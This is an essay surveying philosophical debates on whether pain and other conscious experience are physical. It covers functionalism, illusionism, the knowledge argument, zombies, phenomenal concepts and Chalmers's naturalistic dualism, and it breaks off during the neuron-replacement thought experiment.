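Functionalists define pain by its causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, and a desire to be out of that state. Unless some stronger desire interferes, it also tends to cause wincing or moaning. The cook is in pain because some state of the cook's nervous system plays this role. A cook who keeps quiet to avoid alarming the customers is still in pain under this definition. Behaviourists had difficulty with such cases because they tried to define pain by outward reactions alone.

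The definition looks circular, because it explains one mental word by means of others. David Lewis removed the circularity with a technique of the mathematician Frank Ramsey, which replaces every mental word with a variable:

There are states x, y, z and w such that injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w, as well as wincing or moaning.

Here ∃x means "there is a state x such that". The variables y, z and w stand for the belief, the desire and the anxiety, and a fuller theory would give each its own causes and effects. The only terms left describe injuries, behaviour and causal relations. Someone is in pain if they are in whatever state fits the x position.

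The formula does not require x to be physical. A ghostly state could fit it, so functionalists need a further premise, such as causal closure, to reach physicalism. Lewis supplied one in 1966, when he used functionalism to argue for the identity theory. He reasoned that causal roles define experiences, that physical states in fact play these roles, and that experiences must therefore be those physical states.

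Other functionalists identify pain with the state of having something that plays pain's role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to brittleness, which glass and biscuits share although different physical properties make them brittle. On this view, an octopus could feel pain even if the physical state that plays the role is different from ours. Hill (2019), in *Mind, identity theory of*, regards it as unsettled whether each kind of experience matches one kind of brain state. Part of the disagreement is about how finely to describe the brain, since two people in pain may have brain states that match in a coarse description but differ in a detailed one.

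Critics object that defining pain by its causal role leaves out how pain feels. Lewis replies in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* that being in pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of how that state feels. The inference is valid, but it answers the critics only if the causal role is what makes a state pain.

### Experience as a higher-level description

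Carroll's weak emergence resembles functionalism but makes a slightly different claim. Goff had described physicalists as holding that conscious states are identical to brain states. Carroll prefers to say that certain brain states "correspond" to conscious states, because the two vocabularies describe the same situation and each works without the other. For example, people could say useful things about pain before they had heard of neurons. Carroll compares "having conscious experiences" to "being alive" and "being a table", which are also absent from fundamental physics.

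For both vocabularies to be accurate, they have to agree as time passes. Let s be the complete physical state of the cook and the kitchen, and let C be the map that turns it into a description such as "the cook is in pain". Let Uₜ stand for the laws of physics applied over a time t, and Vₜ for the rough rules of psychology over the same time. The map works if

C(Uₜ(s)) ≈ Vₜ(C(s)).

On the left, someone calculates where all the particles will be in a few seconds and then describes the result in everyday terms. On the right, someone starts from "the cook is in pain" and predicts, as anybody would, that the cook will run their hand under cold water. The two predictions should nearly always match. The same is true of temperature, since people can predict how a pan will cool without following its atoms.

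But this condition does not settle which feeling goes with which physical state. If someone swapped the words "pain" and "itch" everywhere in the map and in the rules of psychology, the predictions about bodies would be just as good. Carroll can reply that the words get their meaning from their place in the rules, so the swap changes only the labels. This reply works if there is nothing more to pain than its role, which Lewis must also assume.

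### What the map is still missing

A complete map would have to specify which physical systems have experiences, what each experience is like, how strong it is, and which physical differences matter. The equation for temperature gives a number for every quantity of gas in a settled state, and it leaves out irrelevant details such as the colour of the container. Nobody has an equation like that for pain. Smart wrote that the difference between brain processes that are experiences and those that are not was "at present unknown", and more than sixty years later Carroll says that we do not know enough to specify the maps.

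This may be ordinary ignorance that more neuroscience would remove. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, thinks the difficulty is different. Before physicists understood heat, people knew it only by what it did, such as expanding the mercury in thermometers and making some gases rise. Once physicists had shown how moving molecules do these things, nothing was left to explain. The discovery that pain is C-fibre firing would likewise explain how a burn makes the cook pull back, but not why the firing hurts, or why it doesn't feel like something else. Levine calls this an explanatory gap, but he does not conclude that physicalism is false.

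Levine also describes a practical problem with matching experiences to physical states. Aliens with hydraulic nervous systems might react to burns exactly as people do, but with opening "D-valves" where people have firing C-fibres. If pain is C-fibre firing, the aliens feel none, but if it is either C-fibre firing or D-valve opening, they do. Both hypotheses fit everything anyone could observe about humans, and Levine sees no evidence that could decide between them. Identifying pain with a functional state doesn't help, because one then has to decide how similar an alien's functional organisation must be to a human's for the alien to feel pain.

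*Explanatory Gap and Phenomenal Concepts* (2004) describes a standard reply, that identities do not need explaining. Someone can ask why astronomers believe that the morning star is the evening star, but it makes little sense to ask why Venus is Venus. Papineau (2011) adds that the impression of a gap comes only from a persistent intuition that dualism is true. On this view, if people fully believed that pain was C-fibre firing, they would stop asking why the two go together.

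Levine anticipates part of this. He accepts that some facts are basic, such as the strength of gravity, but finds it odd that a basic fact should appear only in something as highly organised as a brain. Papineau could answer that an identity is not an extra basic fact. This seems right but incomplete. We still need to know which identity is true, and the aliens remain a problem even for someone with no dualist intuitions.

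### Explaining the judgement instead

Illusionists think the map between physical processes and experience seems impossible to complete because the experience side includes qualities that don't exist. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares this problem to a report of someone moving objects by thought. Scientists could revise physics to allow for the power, explain it by known forces such as electromagnetism, or investigate how the trick works. Frankish recommends the third approach for experience, which means explaining why people judge that they have simple, private inner qualities that no words can describe.

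After the burn, the cook's brain registers where the damage is and how bad it is. It also sets off alarm, a strong urge to make the state stop and a readiness to avoid the pan. On Frankish's view, the cook's introspection represents these processes together as one simple quality, the hurt, and leaves out their detail. Frankish calls the physical property that triggers this representation "quasi-phenomenal". He holds that this property is real, as are the distress and its effects on the cook, but that the simple quality is not.

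Daniel Dennett compared this to the screen of a computer. Dragging an icon into a folder is a useful way to control the machine, although nothing inside the machine looks like an icon or a folder. Dennett acknowledged that the comparison is limited, because there is no viewer in the brain looking at a screen. The illusion consists of the whole person's judgements and reactions, which arise because the brain's systems have limited access to one another. As with many visual illusions, learning about it doesn't remove it. An illusionist who touches a hot pan will still be strongly inclined to judge that it hurts in the ordinary sense.

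Many physicalists take a milder position, accepting that the hurt is real but denying that it is private, indescribable or beyond physics. Frankish doubts that this position is stable and asks what is left of the quality without those features. Most people would reasonably answer that the hurting is left, but they would still have to give the explanation Levine asks for.

Frankish also has a positive argument. If scientists can fully explain people's belief in something without mentioning the thing itself, as they might with UFOs, the belief is no longer evidence for it. Many opponents of physicalism agree that physical causes suffice to explain what the cook says about pain, so for them the cook's words should not be evidence of anything non-physical. Identity theorists can avoid this conclusion because they count the pain among the physical causes of the words. Frankish offers them a more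 general argument, that when something resists physical explanation and can be detected from only one perspective, an illusion is usually the simplest explanation.

### How reliable is introspection?

Illusionism requires that people can be badly wrong about their own minds, and psychologists have shown that they sometimes are. In 1998, Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin had an experimenter stop pedestrians on a university campus and ask for directions. As they talked, two people carrying a door walked between them, and the experimenter changed places with one of the carriers. Only 7 of 15 pedestrians noticed that they were now talking to someone else. When Levin and colleagues later described such changes to other people, most predicted that they would notice.

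Michael Cohen, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson tested awareness of colour in 2020. Participants looked around real-world scenes in virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes, while the researchers removed the colour from everything except the area around where they were looking. In the most extreme condition, less than 5% of the display was in colour, and almost a third of participants still did not notice.

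In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the switches at the time. When they didn't notice, they usually gave reasons, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

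These results support illusionism only indirectly. The pedestrians may have seen the first face vividly but not remembered it well enough to compare it with the second. The people who explained choices they hadn't made were wrong about their reasons, not about a feeling. The colour experiment is more relevant, since most people would say they see colour all around them, but it suggests they are wrong about how much colour they experience, not about whether they experience any. Frankish also distinguishes the extent of experience from its nature, and claims only that mistakes about its extent make mistakes about its nature more credible. None of the participants was attending to a strong pain, the case where a mistake seems least likely.

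### Is the illusion itself an experience?

Critics often object that illusionism contradicts itself. A straight stick can look bent in water, but if it seems to the cook that something hurts, then surely it does hurt. John Searle wrote that for consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality." *The Realist Dilemma* (Beghetto 2024) calls this claim No-Gap and argues that illusionists can reject it.

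Frankish replies by distinguishing two meanings of "seem". If seeming to be in pain means having a state that feels like pain, then anyone who seems to be in pain is in pain. But illusionists mean that the cook's brain represents the cook as having a painful feeling, and a representation need not have the property it represents. For example, a note that reads "the pan is hot" can be cold. An opponent may insist that a convincing representation of pain must itself be painful to some degree. Frankish denies this and holds that what a representation is about depends on its causes and how the brain uses it.

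A subtler version of the objection is that a person who doubts that there is a green patch on the wall can retreat to "there seems to be a green patch", but can hardly retreat further to "there seems to seem to be a green patch". Frankish accepts that people have no everyday way of correcting such reports when they are sincere. Following Dennett, he suggests that people's authority over these reports may be like a novelist's authority over a story, which nobody can correct either.

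This defence shows that illusionism is consistent, so Searle's argument doesn't refute it. The defence doesn't show that illusionism is true. Frankish still needs to explain how a brain represents a quality that nothing has ever had and why the representation is so convincing, which he calls a major challenge. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that experience must be an illusion if physicalism is true. Tartaglia accepts illusionism but rejects physicalism, and objects that combining the two undermines the basis needed to explain how people arrived at a physical picture of the world. Physicalists can answer that instruments and public reports provide that basis. Whether they do is a question about the constraint on knowledge and doesn't affect the consistency of Frankish's view.

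### Whether experience is a datum

Physicalists disagree about whether a complete theory must account for experience. Place and Papineau accept that it must, and try to do so by identifying experiences with physical processes. Frankish rejects the requirement. He agrees that reports of experience are data, but only in the way that reports of a ghost are data, and holds that the best explanation of them may show that they are false.

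*Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, by Chalmers, draws the line in a slightly different place. There, type-B materialists accept that there is something to explain beyond the performance of functions, and they identify it with something physical on the basis of evidence. Type-A materialists deny that there is anything further to explain. They include people who reject experience altogether and functionalists who take the word "pain" to mean a causal role, and who can therefore say that pain is real.

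Carroll's position is hard to classify. He calls conscious states real and describes Frankish's position as close to his own. But he also writes that, to someone who accepts his view, consciousness is "a label we attach to" creatures that behave as conscious ones do. On that reading, once scientists have explained the behaviour and the processes behind it, they have no separate feeling left to explain, which is the type-A position.

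The difference would affect when physicalists considered the explanation complete. Suppose neuroscientists traced every step from the burn to the words "that hurts" and the cook's conviction that the pain had an indescribable quality. Frankish would have the explanation he asked for, but Place would still need to know which of those steps was the pain.

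## Arguments that physics leaves experience out

Place expected scientists to discover which brain process pain is. Many opponents of physicalism think that even a complete description of the brain would leave out the fact that a person in pain feels anything. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) says the main arguments for this view have the same structure. They start with an epistemic gap, the claim that someone who knew every physical truth and reasoned perfectly still couldn't work out the truths about experience. Their conclusion is an ontological gap, which means that experience is something in the world beyond the physical.

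Suppose that P states every physical truth there is, while Q states one truth about experience, such as "the cook is in pain". P entails Q a priori if reasoning alone leads from P to Q, whether or not anyone could do the reasoning in practice. For example, Jackson points out in *Mind and Illusion* that the universe's centre of gravity follows a priori from the masses and positions of its parts, although nobody will ever calculate it.

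### Structure and dynamics

One of Chalmers's arguments depends on the kind of information physics contains:

1. Physicists describe the world only in terms of structure and dynamics.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, one can deduce only more truths about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about experience are not truths about structure and dynamics.
4. Therefore, nobody could deduce the truths about experience from physics.

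Structure means how things are arranged in space and time and the mathematical form of their properties, and dynamics means how these change. In the equation for quantum electrodynamics, for instance, an electron's charge is a number that fixes how strongly the electron and the electromagnetic field affect each other, and the equation doesn't describe what charge is beyond this role.

One objection to premise 1 is that physics is unfinished. Chalmers replies that relativity and quantum theory introduced new structures and dynamics but nothing of a different kind. Physicists introduce new properties to explain how observable things are arranged and how they move, and structure and dynamics have always been enough for that. His argument is an induction from past physics, but a good one. Chalmers allows two exceptions. Future physicists might have to mention experience itself, in which case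 it would be fundamental and physicalism would be false. Or a complete physics might include the intrinsic nature of charge and mass, which Russellian panpsychists think involves experience.

Boiling is an example that supports premise 2. Someone who knew the forces between water molecules and the speeds that heating gives them could work out that the water will boil. That result, even if surprising, is still about where molecules go. Some physicalists try to connect facts like these to experience through representation. They argue that physical facts make it true that the cook's brain represents damage to the hand, and that representing damage in the right way is feeling pain.

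Chalmers objects that "represent" changes its meaning halfway through the argument. If it means responding suitably to damage, the physical facts entail that the brain represents damage, but not that the cook feels anything. If it means experiencing damage, they don't entail that the brain represents it. Goff, in *Putting Consciousness First*, makes a similar complaint about the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who favours an interpretation of quantum theory in which every physical system has a "perspective". In that theory, "perspective" means only that one can't describe a system in isolation from others.

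Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers found a more technical problem. Chalmers counts truths about space as structural, but elsewhere defines spatial terms by the experiences that spatial properties cause. "Square" would then mean, roughly, whatever normally causes experiences of squareness, and some truths about experience would follow trivially from truths about structure. Roelofs replies in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* that a small change to the premise avoids this result and is not ad hoc. That seems right, since physicalists gain nothing by deducing experience from a definition that already mentions it.

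Functionalists reject premise 3. They hold that pain is a causal role, and a causal role is a matter of dynamics. They often compare experience to life. Biologists explained growth, metabolism and reproduction, and nobody now asks what else makes an organism alive. Chalmers replies that vitalists wanted to explain exactly those functions and doubted only that physical processes could perform them. The vitalist philosopher C. D. Broad, for instance, thought that being alive just means behaving in certain ways, and that experience is different.

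Experience also has its own structure. Red is closer to orange than to green, and scientists can place every colour on a map by its hue, lightness and saturation. Goff accepts this but points out that a colour-blind neuroscientist couldn't learn from the map what red looks like. He infers that a theory that can't express redness can't explain it either. This inference needs a further premise, because physicists can explain boiling even though their equations contain no term for it. They can define "boiling" in terms of what molecules do, and premise 3 is that "red" can't be defined in the same way. The main evidence for this premise is what people notice when they attend to their own experience, but functionalists have noticed the same things and draw a different conclusion.

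### Where the green is

In *Does functionalism imply dualism?*, a 2012 post on the web forum LessWrong, Mitchell Porter gives a blunter version of the argument. Shades of green and red exist, since people see them. Particles have no colour in this sense, and arranging them in a pattern makes neither the particles nor the pattern green. Porter thinks the same is true of fields and wave functions. If experiences are in the brain and the brain consists only of such things, nothing in the brain can be the green that people see. Porter thinks that anyone who says a pattern of neural firing is identical to the green has added a property to the pattern. Porter calls this "dualism that doesn't notice it's dualism" in an earlier post, *Consciousness*.

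One forum user pointed out that no atom is labelled "bridge", yet bridges exist. But whether something is a bridge follows from its shape and what it can carry, and Porter denies that green follows from properties like these. Another user said that colours are patterns of neural activity. Porter replied that conscious experience is part of reality, so anyone who thinks that physics covers everything must either explain how such a pattern is actually green or say that nothing is green. The second user answered that certain patterns feel like green from the inside. A third objected that every theory of consciousness faces this difficulty. Porter disagreed, because a dualist theory contains green by construction, whatever its other faults.

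The best answer to Porter's demand that something in the head be literally green came from a user who quoted Smart to argue that an experience of seeing something green need not itself be green. Trees and wallpaper can be green, but a surgeon who finds nothing green in a patient's brain has not shown that anything is missing. The experience of seeing green still has to be accounted for, and someone who knew all about the particles would have to be able to deduce it, which returns the discussion to Chalmers's premises.

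### What Mary learns

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) thought it obvious that no physical information captures the smell of a rose, but he knew that many people disagreed, so he looked for an argument that physicalists would find hard to resist. He imagined Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two groups every time because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one. He argued that physiologists could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour was like.

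Jackson's more famous example uses ordinary colours. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including how light from the sky leads people to say "the sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. The argument runs as follows:

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing red.
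2. When she leaves, she learns a new fact about seeing red.
3. Therefore, not all facts about seeing red are physical facts.

Someone might object to premise 1 by saying that black-and-white lessons can't convey every physical fact. Jackson jokes that the Open University, which taught by television, would then have had to broadcast in colour. He also counts the causal role of each brain state as physical information, so functionalists can't object that Mary's lessons left it out.

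The best-known reply to premise 2 is that Mary gains an ability and no new fact. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that knowing what it is like to see red is the ability to recognise, remember and imagine it. Reading about cycling doesn't enable anyone to ride a bicycle, and nobody concludes that cycling is non-physical. Mary does gain these abilities, but they don't seem to be all she gains. People looking at a precise shade of red know what it is like to see it, yet most of them could not imagine it or pick it out the next day, so they seem to have the knowledge without the abilities.

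Paul Churchland argued that the conclusion does not follow from the premises because "knows about" changes its meaning. On his view, Mary knows the same thing in two ways, first from books and then by having the experience. Jackson replied that the argument concerns what Mary knows, not how she knows it. In a later interview, *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* (Garvey 2011), he compares her to someone who turns a corner and meets a kind of dog that was not on their list. That person discovers that the world contains more kinds of thing than they had thought, and Mary seems to make the same discovery about properties. The question is whether she has met a new property or an old one in an unfamiliar way.

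Jackson had changed sides long before the interview. In 1982 he had accepted that the special qualities of experience have no physical effects. These qualities would then have played no part in moving his pen as he wrote about them, which he came to find very hard to believe. He turns this doubt into an argument in *Postscript on Qualia*. Seeing red leaves a trace in Mary's memory, and her change from not knowing what red is like to knowing has purely physical causes. Jackson's rough rule is that people should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. By that rule, Mary has no reason to think that she has learned anything non-physical.

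The argument is effective against Jackson's own earlier view, but it gives interactionists no reason to change theirs, because Jackson assumes that interactionism is false. It also does not show which premise about Mary is wrong. Jackson addresses that question by explaining why redness seems non-physical. Finding out whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the season normally requires collecting a lot of information. According to Jackson, seeing red conveys equally complicated information at a glance. People usually learn so quickly only about simple intrinsic properties, such as being round, so redness seems to be one too. Since it is clearly not a simple intrinsic physical property, it seems non-physical.

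Jackson therefore now denies premise 2. In his view, Mary enters a new state that represents the tomato as being a certain way, and either she already knew under a different description that tomatoes are that way, or the state misrepresents them. He told Garvey that he wavers between thinking that colour is an illusion and thinking that seeing red represents a complex pattern of similarities, such as being more like blood than like the sky. This account may explain why red seems simple. But Chalmers's objection about the two meanings of "represent" applies here too. Mary could deduce that people's brains carry information about these similarities, and she seems to discover how red looks to someone whose brain carries it.

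### Zombies

In 1982 Jackson preferred the story of Mary to an argument that other philosophers were already using. A zombie, in the philosophical sense, is an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. A zombie cook would burn its hand, pull back and say "that hurts", all without feeling anything. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist, and the argument requires only that they could have existed:

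1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. If zombies are possible, experience is not physical.
4. Therefore, experience is not physical.

The usual support for premise 1 is that people who doubt that anyone else has a mind may be foolish, but do not seem to be contradicting themselves. Jackson thought this too weak to persuade anyone, because some people sincerely deny that they can conceive of zombies, and the philosopher Robert Kirk, who once could conceive of them, had developed doubts.

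An idea can also contain a contradiction that nobody has noticed. Someone who replied to Porter gave an example from computer science, where nobody knows whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly. Both answers seem conceivable, yet one of them is necessarily false, like 2 + 2 = 5. The idea of a physical duplicate of the cook that feels nothing may hide a contradiction in the same way. Chalmers replies that "conceivable" has to mean free of contradiction even on ideal reflection, and that zombies pass this test because nothing about feelings follows from structure and dynamics. His defence of premise 1 therefore relies on the structure-and-dynamics argument.

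An objection to premise 2 comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's work on necessity. We can conceive that water is not H₂O, since chemists had to discover that it is. But if water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else. If the rivers of another world contained some other clear liquid, that liquid would not be water. So some conceivable things are impossible, and zombies might be among them.

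Chalmers answers that someone who conceives of water not being H₂O does have a possible world in mind, the one with XYZ in its rivers, and merely describes it wrongly. He distinguishes two ways of judging a sentence in relation to a world. A world verifies the sentence if the sentence would turn out true on the supposition that this world is the actual one. A world satisfies the sentence if the sentence would have been true there, given how the actual world is. If the actual world turned out to have XYZ in its rivers, water would turn out to be XYZ. So the XYZ world verifies "water is not H₂O", but it does not satisfy it. With this distinction, Chalmers replaces premise 2 with a longer argument:

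1. P & ¬Q is conceivable, where ¬Q means that Q is false.
2. If P & ¬Q is conceivable, some possible world verifies it.
3. If some world verifies P & ¬Q, then some world satisfies it, unless experience depends on the intrinsic nature of matter.
4. If some world satisfies P & ¬Q, physicalism is false.

Step 3 relies on the claim that whatever feels like pain is pain, whereas a liquid can look and taste like water without being water. So a world that verifies "nobody is in pain" also satisfies it. The exception covers worlds that match ours in structure but differ in what matter is in itself, which leaves room for Russellian panpsychism.

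A physicalist who accepts that zombies are conceivable has to reject step 2 for this one case and say that no possible world matches what people conceive. Chalmers calls the resulting link between brain and experience a "strong necessity" and can find no other example. Someone who knew all the physical facts could deduce that genes are made of DNA, but nobody could deduce from them that pain is a brain process. He argues that elsewhere in science, a connection that can't be derived from anything more basic is a law of nature, and laws connect distinct things.

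Jackson rejects this physicalist reply even though he is now a physicalist. In *Mind and Illusion* he considers two descriptions of a hot gas. Either its temperature is the average energy of its molecules, or it has no temperature and the energy alone explains its behavior. People can justify the first only because "temperature" means, roughly, whatever plays a certain role. Without a similar link between the word "pain" and some physical role, he thinks, physicalists could not justify saying that pain is a brain process rather than that there is no pain.

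Premise 3 of the original argument, that physicalism is false if zombies are possible, is the least controversial. A zombie world would be physically identical to the actual world but lack consciousness, and physicalism rules out such a difference. Physicalists can't avoid this conclusion by saying that physicalism only happens to be true of the actual world, because the argument concerns duplicates of the actual world.

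### The mirror image

Carroll turns the argument around with another thing that one might conceive. Imagine a world that contains only physical stuff, without any mental ingredients, and in which the behaviour of that stuff amounts to everything people mean by experience. The new argument is:

1. Physicalist consciousness is conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. If physicalist consciousness is possible, zombies are impossible.
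4. Therefore, zombies are impossible.

Premise 3 can move from one possible world to a claim about all of them if physicalist consciousness means that the physical facts guarantee experience, rather than just happen to accompany it. Here □ means "in every possible world" and ◇ means "in some possible world". The zombie argument concludes that ◇(P & ¬Q). Physicalists believe the negation, □(P → Q). Carroll's argument starts from ◇□(P → Q), and □(P → Q) follows because, in the standard logic of possibility, anything that is possibly necessary is necessary.

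Both arguments are valid and share their second premise, so anyone who thinks they can conceive of both zombies and physicalist consciousness must be wrong about at least one of them or give up premise 2. Carroll concludes that people will find zombies conceivable if and only if they find physicalist consciousness inconceivable. Someone who thinks experience is a way of describing what certain physical systems do will classify a supposed zombie as conscious, since it cries and complains like anyone else, while someone who thinks experience is something further will see only behaviour in Carroll's physical world. Each argument therefore starts from a premise that the other side already rejects.

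Defenders of the zombie argument might claim that their task is easier, because they have to conceive of only one world without feelings, while Carroll has to conceive of a guarantee that holds in all worlds. But on a physicalist view, someone who pictures a normal working brain and adds that it has no experience has not conceived of anything. Carroll also thinks the zombie story should make people more confident in physicalism, because zombies would say the same things about their experience as everyone else does.

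### Two ways of thinking of one state

Many physicalists accept that Mary learns something and that zombies are conceivable, and explain both by how people think about experience. They hold that the cook has two concepts of a single brain state, the one a neuroscientist would use and a phenomenal concept, which the cook applies directly on feeling the pain. Because no reasoning leads from one concept to the other, it will always seem that the brain state could occur without the pain. Likewise, Mary gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* argues on these grounds that the arguments against physicalism are compatible with physicalist accounts of how experiences feel.

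Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, describes several theories of what makes phenomenal concepts special. Brian Loar compares them to the ability to recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. People recognise the cactus by how it looks to them, but Loar thinks a phenomenal concept picks out the experience directly. Others compare phenomenal concepts to "now". Someone could know the whole history of the world and still not know what time it is now, yet nobody concludes that "now" names something non-physical. Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to quotation marks, because the experience itself is part of the thought, as a quoted word is part of a sentence.

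Chalmers has a "master argument" against all such theories. Let C be whatever feature of people's concepts a theory uses. Let E be people's epistemic situation, meaning which of their beliefs about experience are true, justified and informative. The strategy succeeds only if P explains C and C explains E. Now ask whether one can conceive of physical duplicates of people who lack C:

1. If P & ¬C is conceivable, then P does not fully explain C, and there is a new explanatory gap in place of the old one.
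2. If P & ¬C is not conceivable, then zombies have C. But zombies do not share people's epistemic situation, so C does not explain it.
3. Therefore, either P does not explain C, or C does not explain E.

The crucial claim is that zombies do not share that situation. When Zombie Mary leaves her room, she can now sort red things from green ones and think "I am in this state now". Chalmers holds that she learns nothing like what Mary learns, because she has no inner life. This also counts against the comparison with "now". Someone who knew all the objective facts would know the fact that Mary expresses by "this state now", but might still not know what red is like for her.

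The philosopher Katalin Balog replies that zombies could have true beliefs of a similar kind, about their own brain states. Chalmers answers that this is not what people have in mind when they conceive of a zombie. Murillo-Lara raises a different objection to premise 2. Zombies lack a kind of mental state that people have, so if sharing people's epistemic situation requires having all their psychological attributes, zombies could not share it whatever C was. Their failure to share it therefore does not show whether C is a good explanation.

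Physicalists can also accept the first half of the dilemma. Chalmers considers this their most reasonable response and grants that it leaves physicalism unrefuted. If they accept that pain is a brain process although nobody can deduce this, they can say the same about the special features of phenomenal concepts. But they then need another reason, perhaps the causal argument for physicalism, to believe that the gap in explanation does not reflect a gap in the world. So phenomenal concepts can help make physicalism coherent, but they do not provide a neutral rebuttal that opponents have to accept.

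### What would follow

If at least one of these arguments is sound, then P does not entail Q, and the complete physical truth leaves open whether the cook is in pain. The world would then have at least one basic feature missing from the physicist's description. Chalmers illustrates this with an image borrowed from Kripke, in which God creates all the physical processes and then has more work to do to ensure that there is experience.

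None of these arguments would show that a physicist's prediction is wrong. The zombie cook's hand moves exactly as the real cook's does, because P is true in both worlds by definition, and Mary's textbooks contain no errors. Nor do the arguments require causal closure. If pains do move neurons, P still includes every movement, and a zombie world would contain the same movements with some of their causes missing. Chalmers sees three possibilities. Experience might fill causal gaps in physics. Laws of nature might attach it to physical processes that it does not affect. Or it might be the intrinsic nature of the things whose behaviour physicists already describe correctly. Only the first could require changing the equations, and Chalmers thinks even that might not. In standard quantum theory, measurement already collapses a spread-out state into a definite one, and conscious observation could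 be what triggers the collapse.

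## Dualism that adds laws and leaves physics unchanged

Someone who accepts these arguments but also trusts the known equations can keep both by adding new natural laws. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, proposes this and calls the result naturalistic dualism. He models it on nineteenth-century physics, when mechanical processes could not explain electricity and magnetism, so Maxwell and others added electric charge and electromagnetic forces to the basic ingredients of physics. Chalmers wants to add experience in the same way, alongside mass, charge and space-time. His theory would not explain why experience exists at all, but physicists don't explain why matter exists either, and this isn't considered a flaw in their theories.

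Let s again be the complete physical state and Uₜ the laws of physics applied over a time t. The view then has two parts:

s(t) = Uₜ(s(0)), and e(t) = L(s(t)).

The first equation is ordinary physics. The second is a psychophysical law L, which gives the experiences e that go with a physical state. This is a constraint on laws, because a list of the fundamental laws without L would be incomplete. But e does not appear in the first equation, so the cook's neurons do exactly what a physicist would predict. *Quanta and Qualia* (Kent 2016) starts from a rule of nearly the same form and adds that the rule may give no experience at all for some systems.

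Carroll's weak emergence also maps physical states to experiences, but that map translates one description of the world into another, while L is a further fact about the world.

The comparison with charge is imperfect because charged particles accelerate in an electric field, so Maxwell changed what physicists predicted when he added charge to physics. Carroll makes this objection to panpsychists, who also compare experience to charge, and asks what the comparison illuminates if experience doesn't move anything. Chalmers's partial answer is that experience is itself one of the things that need explaining, whereas physicists needed charge to explain how things move.

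### Candidates for the new laws

Chalmers expects the basic psychophysical laws to be as simple as those of physics. A list that paired every brain state with its own feeling would hardly count as a law. Kent points out that the laws would also have to be selective, because only some of the information in a brain appears in experience. For example, someone who burns a hand feels the burn but not the calcium concentration in any particular neuron.

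Chalmers's first principle, structural coherence, addresses this selection. He uses "awareness" in a purely functional sense, to mean that information is directly available for controlling behaviour in general, including speech. According to the principle, people experience the information that is available in this way, and the structure of their experience matches the structure of that information. For example, the three dimensions of colour experience match three axes along which the visual system analyses light, and a more intense pain has a greater effect on what the brain does next. If the principle holds, neuroscientists can explain the structure of experience indirectly, by explaining the structure of awareness, and might even learn something about the experience of bats. Chalmers reads several theories of the brain basis of consciousness, such as Francis Crick and Christof Koch's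 proposal about 40-hertz oscillations, as accounts of how brains make information available.

The principle of structural coherence does not determine everything about an experience. If someone's experiences of red and green were swapped but all the similarities and differences between colours stayed the same, the structure would not change. Chalmers doesn't consider the principle a basic law, because "available for control" is a high-level description of a brain. His candidate for a basic law connects experience with information, and he calls that part of his theory especially speculative.

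The evidence for structural coherence comes from people's own experience and from what others report, because nobody can observe another person's experience in an experiment. This evidence is biased because people can report only information that is available for report. If some experiences occurred without awareness in Chalmers's sense, nobody would mention them, and the principle would still appear to hold.

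### Replacing neurons with chips

Chalmers's second principle, organisational invariance, concerns what a conscious system can be made of. It implies that a silicon copy of the cook's brain, with a chip for every neuron and the same pattern of interactions, would feel the same pain. The relevant pattern is the functional organisation. To specify it, one lists a number of components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which the states change. For component i, the rule has the form

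xᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(x₁(t), …, xₙ(t), inputs),

with a similar rule for the outputs. Nothing in the formula depends on what the components are. The description must be detailed enough to settle how the system would behave, which for a brain probably means describing individual neurons. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping twin does not share the cook's pain.

Functionalists would agree about the silicon brain, but they think being in pain consists in having the right organisation. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends only a law of nature, so under other laws the same organisation could occur without any feeling. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that even if the principle is true, there may be no conscious systems made of anything except neurons and similar cells, because the laws of nature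 may prevent other materials from having the required organisation.

Many philosophers find the principle hard to believe. Ned Block imagined the population of China organised like the neurons of a brain, and John Searle imagined water pipes organised the same way. Both thought that such a system would clearly have no experience. Chalmers answers that it is just as hard to believe that 10¹¹ neurons produce experience, yet they do. He uses a thought experiment to get beyond this exchange of intuitions.

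Suppose that a person with a throbbing headache is watching a noisy basketball game, with players in bright red and yellow uniforms, and that a robot with silicon chips has exactly the same functional organisation but no experience. We replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to the same electrical and chemical signals and produces the same outputs, then replace its neighbour and connect the two chips directly. After enough replacements, the person's brain is a copy of the robot's. The person's behaviour never changes, because the functional organisation stays the same, but the experience must disappear somewhere along the way.

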